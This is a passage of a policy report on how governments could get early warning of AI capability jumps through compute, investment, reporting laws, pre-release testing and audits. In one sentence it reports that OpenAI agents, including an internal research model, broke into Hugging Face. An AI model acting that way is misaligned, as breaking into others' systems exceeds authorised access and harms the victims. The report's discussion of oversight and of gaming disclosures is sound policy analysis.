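The notice only has to give the estimated FLOP, to two significant figures, and the estimation method. A developer that wants an exemption should send much more, including the model's expected capabilities and any forecasts of its benchmark scores. The Commission therefore gets capability forecasts for models that their developers consider unremarkable, but only a FLOP estimate for the strongest models.

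The guidelines also treat everything a developer does to a model after the main pretraining run as work on the same model. OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o, so if the duty to notify had applied in 2024, a notice for GPT-4o would apparently have covered o1 too. The Commission would then have received no new notice before that year's largest jump in capability. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also send a fuller report on each model's risks, but normally only by the time the model goes on sale.

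Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to check what developers tell it. It can evaluate models before release, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office could in principle use such requests to obtain internal test scores, but only to check whether a company is complying with the Act.

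It is unclear whether the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research before they go on the market, but under the guidelines a model's lifecycle begins with pretraining. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that internal models are exempt. The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI later disclosed that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

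### The American rule that lapsed

The United States once required earlier and fuller reports than the EU does. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, companies had to notify the government of current or planned work on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, describe how they protected the models from theft, and share the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The Commerce Department collected the first reports through a survey in 2024.

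In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Officials could have learned of a training run six months before it began, or about a year before the model's release. A company with nothing to report would have had to affirm that each quarter, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). These affirmations would have been true negative indications, in Grabo's term, which satellite images and press reports almost never provide.

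The rule covered clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 50,500 H100s with 8-bit numbers or 101,000 with 16-bit numbers. At 35 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 33 days. A developer willing to wait 90 days would need only 18,600 H100s with 8-bit numbers, so it could do a reportable run without having to report the cluster.

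President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and his administration described its requirements as burdensome. The bureau never finalised the rule.

The American threshold would have given poor warning of the releases in the previous section. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 probably took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither was a jump in capability. By Epoch AI's estimates, o1 took at most about 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including GPT-4o's training, which is below the American threshold. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, including its base model, which is below the EU's threshold as well.

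### How many models a threshold catches

A threshold set in FLOP catches more models every year because compute gets cheaper. In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP and two had passed 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many will have done so by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90% interval |
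|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

They first projected the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided the training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, assuming that each year's largest run takes between 5 and 50 per cent of that year's training compute.

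The forecast may be too high, since Denain and Wu's estimate implies that final training runs took only about 5 per cent of OpenAI's compute. But Kumar and Manning used a database that omits many less prominent models, so their count is too low. They also caution that their figures are not a count of regulated models. Some models will never be offered in Europe, and companies that substantially modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own.

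Even so, the median implies that about three models a month will cross the EU's threshold. At that rate, a notification alone would be almost no evidence of a coming jump in capability. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. According to a document on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the code's safety chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

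Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would reduce notifications but miss some of the strongest models, because most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less compute than that. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest run, covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. A manageable 14 to 16 or so models a year would qualify. But if one company trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10²⁷ and exclude a better model that a rival had trained with less compute.

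Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds for a more modest purpose, as a first filter for deciding which models officials should examine. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it easily before training and a cloud company can confirm it. They recommend capability tests for deciding what to do about a model. This argument still holds, but their advice to count only pretraining compute is out of date. They gave that advice because later training usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14 per cent. The compute used for reinforcement learning has since grown enormously, and a developer could now do a large part of its training outside such a count. The EU's count includes later training.

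### Summaries of risk from California and New York

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), in force since January 2026, is the main American source of regular information about models before release. It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless a developer sets another schedule in writing, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*.

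Three months is too long between summaries. If a model spends two months inside the company, there is a one-in-three chance that the company releases it before the next summary is due. Otherwise, the summary arrives one month before release on average. For a model that spends four months inside, the average is 2.5 months. Monthly summaries would raise these averages to 1.5 and 3.5 months, and would cover both models before release.

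The summaries describe risks, so they may contain few scores. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks no later than the day it releases the model. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The state can pass incident reports to the federal government, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from state public records requests.

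New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out in a 2026 report that neither law requires developers to disclose anything specific about how much of their research is done by AI. It adds that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in.

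### Testing before release

Government testers learn more than any reporting law requires companies to disclose, because they can use the models themselves. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases in late 2024.

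Such tests can show which skills have improved and by how much, and the developer can't easily fake the results. But the testers often have only days or weeks, and the developer decides when they start. Companies can also release a model before giving testers access. In August 2025 Time magazine reported that Google had given the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Officials need no agreement to test models that anyone can download, but they can test them only once everyone else has them. CAISI has evaluated DeepSeek's models in this way.

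In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, by which time the developer may have used the model for a month or more. The order ruled out licensing. On 12 June, however, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes this as a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell how many models it has covered or how early the government got access to them.

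The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, could provide another source of information. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could examine the same kind of data that METR examined at Anthropic, but the government would get early warning only if they had to report to it promptly.

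### Electricity and export records

Utilities and licensing offices hold records that can help forecast AI, though they were collected for other purposes. A developer that wants hundreds of megawatts must request a connection from a utility, usually years before it needs the power. Many requests are speculative, but governments can screen them better than the public can. A 2025 Texas law requires anyone requesting 75 MW or more to disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. The EU collects annual energy figures from data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment, but these describe the previous year.

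Unlike satellite images, second-by-second electricity readings might show a grid operator that a large pretraining run has started, about three months before it finishes. The chips in such a run calculate and exchange data in step, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls with them. A site that serves thousands of customers or runs hundreds of small experiments draws power more evenly. Data center operators increasingly smooth the swings from large runs with batteries or filler calculations to protect the grid, which would also hide the run. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the grid's records at all.

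Export licences give the American government a partial count of foreign compute. A company that wants to sell restricted AI chips to China must name the buyer, the number of chips and their intended use, and the law keeps these applications confidential. The chips must then be shipped, installed and used for training, so the licence probably precedes a model by half a year or more. Licence records miss chips that are smuggled into China or that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP wants the Bureau of Industry and Security to track where American chips are sold, which would make both gaps easier to measure.

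### Proposals to report how much research AI does

None of the reporting laws now in force requires a developer to report the internal measurements that would give the earliest warning. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, propose that policymakers consider requiring standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. Their list includes:

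- the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce;
- the pace of progress, for example in algorithmic efficiency;
- how a company divides its research spending among people, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research;
- how it supervises those systems, and any incidents involving them.

The third item would help settle the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli over how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI has caused. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest duties to the companies whose systems are best at AI research, instead of those that use the most compute. This would cover a developer with such systems even if it stays below 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would first require an agreed test of research ability. They also suggest placing independent supervisors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Pachocki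 of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic are co-authors, so the idea has some support inside the companies it would bind.

IFP would like companies to publish much of the same information, along with the gap between their internal and public models, but opposes requiring this by law. It would limit compulsory disclosure to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protections and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

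Companies mainly object that the figures would help competitors. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions to METR's assessment. IFP considers this risk manageable for general facts about how AI improves, since the leading American and Chinese companies probably know them already, but accepts that new breakthroughs may need to stay secret. Confidential reports to a government would partly address the objection, but they would also put several companies' most valuable secrets in one place, where a foreign intelligence service could steal them.

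The objection about burden is stronger for small companies than for the largest developers, which already track such figures for their own use. Heim and Koessler warn that a fixed compute threshold will cover more small companies as computing gets cheaper.

Several bills before Congress in December 2026 would give the federal government some of this information:

- The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require periodic confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours.
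- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so officials would have to receive information about each advanced model beforehand.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. That would be the fullest access of all, but Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) notes that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

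### China's channels

Chinese companies must register a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. The rules have applied since August 2023, and hundreds of services have registered. Regulators see a product before its users do, but the assessment focuses on prohibited content, such as politically sensitive answers, and much less on what the model can do. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only for its own research. The published lists of approved services give foreign analysts little early warning, because approval comes just before the launch or after an earlier version is known.

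The Chinese government probably knows more about its companies' chips. Officials approve large data centres and their energy use, and in August 2025 regulators reportedly questioned Tencent, ByteDance and others about their purchases of Nvidia chips. Nobody outside the government seems to know whether anyone combines this information with data about models. Chinese scholars have proposed an AI law that would use training compute as one criterion for identifying "critical AI", according to Heim and Koessler. In November 2026 the national planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

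Foreign governments can't order a Chinese developer to report to them unless it sells its models in their markets. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies instead collect information from Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leaders and chip companies. It wants analysts to have all the raw material so that they can produce "indications and warning", the kind of analysis Grabo taught. By the same reasoning, American regulators would be a good target for Chinese spies, which gives some weight to the companies' worry about the information they give them.

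## Combining the indicators into one warning

No family of indicators is at once early, specific, hard to fake and open to everyone. The table rates each family on these four criteria, using findings from the earlier sections. "The five releases" are o1, R1, Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Claude Fable 5.

| Family | Lead time | Resolution | Manipulability | Public availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Long: 9–20 months before four of the five releases, none before o1 | Low: a shortlist of developers; GPT-4.5's larger run gave a weaker model than o1 | Hard to fake: estimates of a building's power fall within a factor of 1.4 four times in five | Good, but the main database covers only 46% of world capacity |
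| Investment | Up to 2 years before the compute for spending forecasts; 0.5–9 months before release for funding signs | Very low: no skill, often no developer | Hard in certified filings, easy in announcements | Good for listed companies, poor for ByteDance and Huawei |
| Researchers and papers | Long: 9–15 months | Medium: the company, and the skill if the person is a specialist | Easy to hide a team by moving existing staff | Mixed: press reports take days, conference data 16 months |
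| Public benchmarks | None for the model tested, about a year for a trend | High for the model tested; a trend gives the level but no company | Fairly easy: Meta tested 27 variants privately before Llama 4 | Full |
| Leaks | 2–10 months | From one vague skill (Q*) to a company and three skills (Mythos) | Hard to judge: Anthropic confirmed the Mythos draft, but Reuters could not verify Q* | Full, but by accident |
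| Notices required by law | About half a year in the EU | Low: the developer and its FLOP | Easy to avoid by staying under the threshold | Government only |
| Pretraining loss | More than the 2–4 months a model stays inside | Low: it ranked GPT-4.5 above o3 | Easy: a developer can worsen it without harming the product | Developer only, unless it publishes |
| Scores of unreleased models | 2–4 months in 2026 | High: company, skill and size of gain | Harder: outsiders can check after release | Developer and the testers it admits |
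| AI's share of research | Possibly a year or more | Low: a pace, but no skill | Easy: it depends on definitions | Developer; METR saw more than it could publish |

No family of indicators gives a year's notice of a specific skill, and those that identify a skill are private, accidental or late. Sarma and colleagues seem more optimistic about the early indicators, since they rate both compute trends and capital investment "high" for robustness, but their rating measures how consistent and independent a signal is as a guide to the direction of AI over many years. A ministry that wants to know about the next model needs a different rating, and it should not treat compute and investment as independent signals.

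### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule shows how much a signal should change a forecast. It uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before a signal, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Suppose a government thinks a developer has a 20 per cent chance of a capability jump within a year, so the prior odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Three signals then arrive: the developer opens a site far larger than any it has used before, it raises an unusually large sum, and its reported pretraining loss falls well below trend. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these likelihood ratios.

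| Evidence so far | Ratio, if independent | Odds | Probability | Corrected ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.25 | 20% | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Compute signal | 2 | 0.5 | 33% | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Investment signal | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1.1 | 0.55 | 35% |
| Internal loss signal | 4 | 4 | 80% | 4 | 2.2 | 69% |

The correction is needed because the investment funds the site. Considered alone, a funding surge might be twice as common before a jump as before a quiet year. But once the government knows about the site, it should expect a surge whether or not a jump follows. If 88 per cent of large sites that precede a jump come with a funding surge, and so do 80 per cent of other large sites, the surge's likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 88 ÷ 80 = 1.1.

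Even 69 per cent may be too high. A larger training run also lowers the loss, so a forecaster who already knows the loss learns less from the site. If this overlap cut the ratio for compute from 2 to 1.2 and the ratio for investment to 1, the final odds would be 0.25 × 4 × 1.2 = 1.2, a probability of 55 per cent. The same three signals can therefore give anything from 55 to 80 per cent, depending on how the forecaster treats the overlap.

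A report can also lower the estimate. Suppose an unusual fall in loss precedes 40 per cent of jumps and 10 per cent of quiet years, which gives the ratio of 4 used above. If loss instead stays on trend, the ratio is 60 ÷ 90 = 0.67, and the probability falls from 20 to 14 per cent. The reduction is small because some jumps, such as o1, happen with no change in loss. If the developer reports nothing, the probability stays at 20 per cent.

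### How economists combine indicators

Economists have combined indicators for decades. The best-known result is the Leading Economic Index for the United States, which the Conference Board, a business research group, publishes every month. Its ten components include factory working hours, new unemployment claims, building permits, share prices and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

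The Conference Board's *Updating the Composite Indexes* explains the calculation with an example. Average weekly hours in manufacturing fell from 41.8 in March to 41.4 in April, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. Find the percentage change, measured against the average of the two months: 200 × (41.4 − 41.8) ÷ (41.4 + 41.8) = −0.96.
2. Multiply by a factor that makes every component equally volatile, so that share prices don't drown out factory hours. The factor for hours was 0.278, which gives −0.27.
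3. Add up the results for all ten components, which came to 0.09, and subtract 0.03 to match the index's long-run growth to that of the economy.
4. Apply the remaining 0.06 per cent to the previous level. The index rose from 105.2 to 105.26.

This procedure gives steady components more weight than volatile ones, regardless of how well each has predicted recessions. Likelihood ratios instead weight each signal by its past accuracy, but they require a track record.

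The Conference Board uses duration, depth and diffusion to decide when a fall in its Leading Economic Index means a recession. According to its *US Leading Economic Index® (LEI) Fell Further in January* (2024), the index must have fallen by more than 4.4 per cent over six months, and more than half of its components must be weakening. On average, the index turns about seven months before the economy does.

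In an independent test, *Which leading indicators have done better at signaling past recessions?* (Kelley, 2019) compared how often each of 17 indicators could tell a month that preceded a recession from one that didn't. The Conference Board's index was right 97 per cent of the time when the recession was one to three months away. Beyond about a year, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates did best, but its success rate fell from 89 per cent at 14 months to 75 per cent at 24, where guessing would score 50. Even in a field with good data, early signals are much weaker than late ones, and different indicators work best at different lead times.

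Kelley then built a simpler composite, the share of the 17 indicators that had crossed their own warning thresholds. Nine months ahead, it performed like this:

| Alarm when | Recession months caught | False alarms in other months | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of indicators warn | 83% | 15% | about 5.5 | 43% |
| 80% of indicators warn | 26% | 3% | about 8.7 | 54% |

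The last column follows from Bayes' rule, given that only 12 per cent of months since 1971 were in recession. The sensitive alarm catches most recessions, but when it sounds it is wrong more often than right. The strict one misses three-quarters of recession months and is still wrong almost half the time it sounds. These figures overstate how well the alarms work, because Kelley chose the thresholds to fit the same past he tested them on and used data that statistical agencies had since revised.

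### The recession that did not come

In December 2022, *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (Ozyildirim, 2022) gave the Conference Board's forecast that a recession would start around the end of that year or early in 2023. The economy kept growing, but in January 2024 the organisation still expected output to shrink in the second and third quarters of that year (The Conference Board, *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December*). It withdrew the recession signal a month later because six of the index's ten components had improved over the previous six months.

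Business Insider reported one explanation from the investment research firm Ned Davis Research. Five of the ten components track goods and three track finance, while only unemployment claims capture services, which make up most of the economy. When consumers shifted spending from goods to services, several components fell together, so the diffusion rule, which is meant to show that weakness is widespread, counted one cause many times. An AI index with separate entries for chip sales, capital spending, cloud contracts and data centre construction would have the same flaw, so a composite should count each cause once, however many data series reflect it.

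A false alarm also changes how people use an indicator afterwards. By June 2025 the Conference Board's rule had signalled a recession for three months running, according to PYMNTS's *Third Straight Conference Board Drop Flags Recession Risk for Credit Portfolios*, but the Board declined to forecast one.

In 1991 Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch found that the Leading Economic Index performed well on revised data but did not improve forecasts made with the figures available at the time, as McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2004) recount in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*. The index did better in later tests that kept the list of components constant, but a constant list gives a forecaster in the 1970s components that economists selected later because they had worked. An AI index would have this problem more severely, since Epoch AI has already revised its main databases, which are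 about a year old.

The economists' task is also easier in two ways. First, they have fifty years of monthly data and an agreed committee that dates recessions, whereas AI has had perhaps two jumps since 2024 and there is no agreed list of them. Second, a recession is one event for a whole country, whereas a government wants to know which AI developer will gain which skill. It therefore needs a separate calculation for each developer, because an industry average would hide the differences between them.

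### Three ways to organise the watching

| Design | Earliest sign | First specific warning | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sources only | A year or more ahead, from construction | 2–4 months, if someone leaks or the developer shows a preview | Misses gains that need little compute |
| Open sources and compulsory reports | The same, plus a notice half a year ahead | 1–2.5 months on average, if reports include internal scores every quarter | Forms ask for the wrong thing, and developers fill them in |
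| Both, plus evaluators inside the developers | The same, plus changes in methods and research pace | The whole 2–4 months that a model stays inside, and possibly earlier | Depends on a few skilled people and on the developer's cooperation |

A government that relied on open sources would have had useful warning of four of the five releases, but two of the best warnings came from mistakes or disloyalty. Anthropic left its Mythos draft on a public server, and employees talked to reporters about Strawberry. Before the leak, open sources contained nothing specific about Mythos except that its predecessor was already good at finding security flaws.

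Compulsory reports make warning less dependent on luck, but today's laws don't require the internal measurements that would give the earliest warning. According to Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, Ajeya Cotra of METR has proposed that companies publish their highest internal benchmark scores on fixed dates, perhaps every three months, instead of when they launch a product. Otherwise a company could sell models slightly better than its rivals' while keeping a far stronger one to itself.

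The lead times in the table assume quarterly reports, which can arrive after the release of a model kept internal for only two months. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that developers disclose every two weeks how they divide their compute between research, customers and other uses. The proposal was meant to verify an agreed slowdown, but the same schedule would suit early warning. A score reported every two weeks would reach the government an average of one week after the developer measured it, giving about seven weeks' notice before the release of a model kept internal for two months.

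The choice of figures matters as much as the schedule. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, which leaves that measure little room to rise. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision has more room, having risen from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Cotra would also track the proportion of code changes that AI systems both write and review, and how much decision-making authority companies give them.

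Cotra doubts that a government agency should be the only reader of such reports. The best indicators are still changing, and she expects a small agency with few technical staff to interpret them slowly and to struggle to convince anyone else. She compares this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments could hardly have acted as they did if they alone had held the key data. Companies want secrecy, however, and she thinks an anonymous industry average would not protect them, because there are so few leading developers that readers could guess each company's figures.

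Evaluators inside the developers can ask questions that reporting forms leave out. In the summer of 2024, an evaluator at OpenAI could have asked to see the demonstrations of Strawberry that Reuters' sources described, while a report on compute would have shown nothing unusual. But the post would have to be permanent, because METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which is longer than some models now spend inside the company. Evaluators who spend years in one company may also come to share its views, as bank supervisors sometimes do.

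Inside access would be most valuable if AI systems began to speed up AI research sharply. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems took over all of this research and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about 18 months. The three months between quarterly reports would then bring as much progress as two and a half years do today. The estimate rests on limited data about how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and a shortage of compute for experiments could prevent the speedup. Even so, a reporting schedule that works in 2026 could become useless while the law that set it is still in force.

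### Staged responses

A government doesn't have to choose one level of alarm. Acting makes sense when

probability of a jump > cost of acting ÷ damage the action would prevent

if a jump comes. Suppose that hiring extra testers costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of damage. Hiring them is worthwhile at any probability above 5 per cent, so the 20 per cent starting estimate already justifies it. Delaying a release might cost $750 million and prevent $1 billion of damage, which requires 75 per cent. In the worked example, a government that counted compute and investment as independent would have reached 80 per cent and delayed the release. With the overlap removed, it would have stopped at 69 per cent or lower and looked for more evidence.

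These illustrative sums don't account for how hard the harm from premature regulation is to see. Sarma and colleagues point out that this harm is diffuse and partly invisible, since nobody can count the research that people never pursued, while the harm from failing to prepare is vivid. Officials are therefore likely to underestimate the harm from the more burdensome steps, which is a reason to require more evidence for them than the formula suggests.

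| Stage | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | One early sign that is unusual by the developer's own standards, such as a very large site or a specialist's move | Buy satellite images, assign an analyst, keep testers under contract |
| Ask | Two signs with different causes that point to the same developer | Request internal scores and compute plans, book testing time, tell operators of hospitals and power grids to hurry their repairs |
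| Act | A confirmed test result for a specific dangerous skill | Give defenders access first, organise emergency repairs, postpone the release if the law allows |

For Anthropic's Mythos generation, the New Carlisle cluster would have started the watching in December 2024. The security flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 found in February 2026 would have justified asking, four months before Fable 5's release. The leaked draft in March was a strong reason to ask again, but it contained no scores, so the costly stage would have waited until testers confirmed the skill. OpenAI's announcement that it was training GPT-4.5 would also have started the watching, and the November 2024 leak about the model's modest gains would have ended it before much was spent. Both examples benefit from hindsight, because it was easy to fit the stages to events that had already happened.

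Staging saves effort but misses some jumps. Take the earlier invented sample of 60 quarters, in which an indicator gave a signal before four of the six jumps and in 18 quiet quarters. Suppose that a close inspection detects 80 per cent of coming jumps and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet quarters:

| Approach | Inspections | Jumps caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect only after an early signal | 22 | 3.2 of 6 | 0.9 |
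| Inspect every quarter | 60 | 4.8 of 6 | 2.7 |

Waiting for the early signal avoids 38 inspections and two-thirds of the false alarms, but it misses a third of the jumps that constant inspection would have caught, because those jumps, like o1, leave no early trace. A government can catch some of them by inspecting a few developers at random. It also makes sense to collect the easiest measurements, such as regular internal scores, from every leading developer without waiting for a signal.

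Signals should also expire. The Conference Board's recession warning stayed in force for fourteen months, and each month without a recession should have weakened it. A government could decide in advance that a signal lapses after, say, twelve months unless a new one supports it.

Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking plans that assume slow progress if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. If Anthropic's 26 per cent kept growing by five points a month, it would pass 50 per cent around the end of 2026, although the company's definition may not match theirs. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare measures beforehand, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow once the evidence arrived.

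### A rival state that reports nothing

For a rival state that discloses nothing, a government has only open sources and its spies, whichever design it has chosen at home.

Those sources can't rule out a jump. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 3 to 6 per cent of the chips smuggled into China, on the central estimate, and a state could hide it in one medium-sized building. In the worked example, hearing nothing about a foreign developer leaves the government's estimate at its starting 20 per cent, while a clean inspection might have lowered its estimate for an American developer well below that. Officials who see alarming reports about domestic companies and nothing about foreign ones could easily draw the opposite conclusion.

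The rival may also never release its model. If a state kept a system for its intelligence services, outsiders would have no benchmark score or release date to check the earlier signals against. Chinese companies currently publish many of their best models, which lets outsiders measure them, but a government that wanted secrecy could stop that.

Domestic reports still help indirectly, by showing what a rival could do. If an inspector learns that a domestic developer has made a large gain with little compute, any state with a few tens of thousands of chips could make the same gain once the method spreads. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 1.3 to 2.1 years to catch up, which gives defenders a rough deadline without any information from the rival, although a rival that stole the model could catch up sooner.

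### A developer that games what the government watches

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Benchmarks are the familiar example, because developers gain from high scores. Sarma and colleagues report that when researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU, a test of expert knowledge, GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57 per cent of the time.

An early-warning system creates the opposite incentive. A developer that expects a strong signal to bring inspections or delays will try to look ordinary. If the system uses only open sources, the developer can rent compute in several places and withhold its best benchmark scores until launch, but it can't easily hide a gigawatt site. Compulsory reports give it more to manipulate. Dean and Larsen warn that a disclosure of compute use can mislead without a deliberate lie, for example if staff label work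 that improves models as safety research or leave out compute that another company runs for them. They think their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

One of their checks is to take the work that a company says does not improve its models' capabilities, draw perhaps 30 projects from it at random in proportion to their compute, and publish descriptions of them. If a tenth of the compute for that work really went to improving capabilities, the chance that the sample would include no such project is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. The check works only if the descriptions are accurate, so an auditor would have to read some of the code.

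Comparing families of indicators makes cheating harder, because a company that fakes one figure has to make the others agree. A fleet like Anthropic's at the end of 2025 would supply about 400 million H100-equivalent hours every two weeks, so a report of 100 million would plainly be false. But the outside estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 280 million to 580 million hours, so the company could leave out a quarter of its compute without contradicting the satellite images. To catch that, an auditor would also need the cloud providers' invoices.

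Evaluators inside the company are harder to fool because they can choose new tests and talk to the staff. But they still rely on the company to tell them which models exist, so a model could be hidden from them. Legal protection for employees who report hidden models would reduce that risk, and so would checking the evaluators' list of models against the compute records.

A government could also keep some indicators secret or change them often, as benchmark designers do with their questions, because developers can't tune a figure they don't know about. But the public can't scrutinize secret indicators, and Cotra considers that scrutiny necessary for interpreting them. Companies also can't prepare data that nobody has asked them to keep. The practical compromise is probably to publish the core measurements and let evaluators add others without notice.
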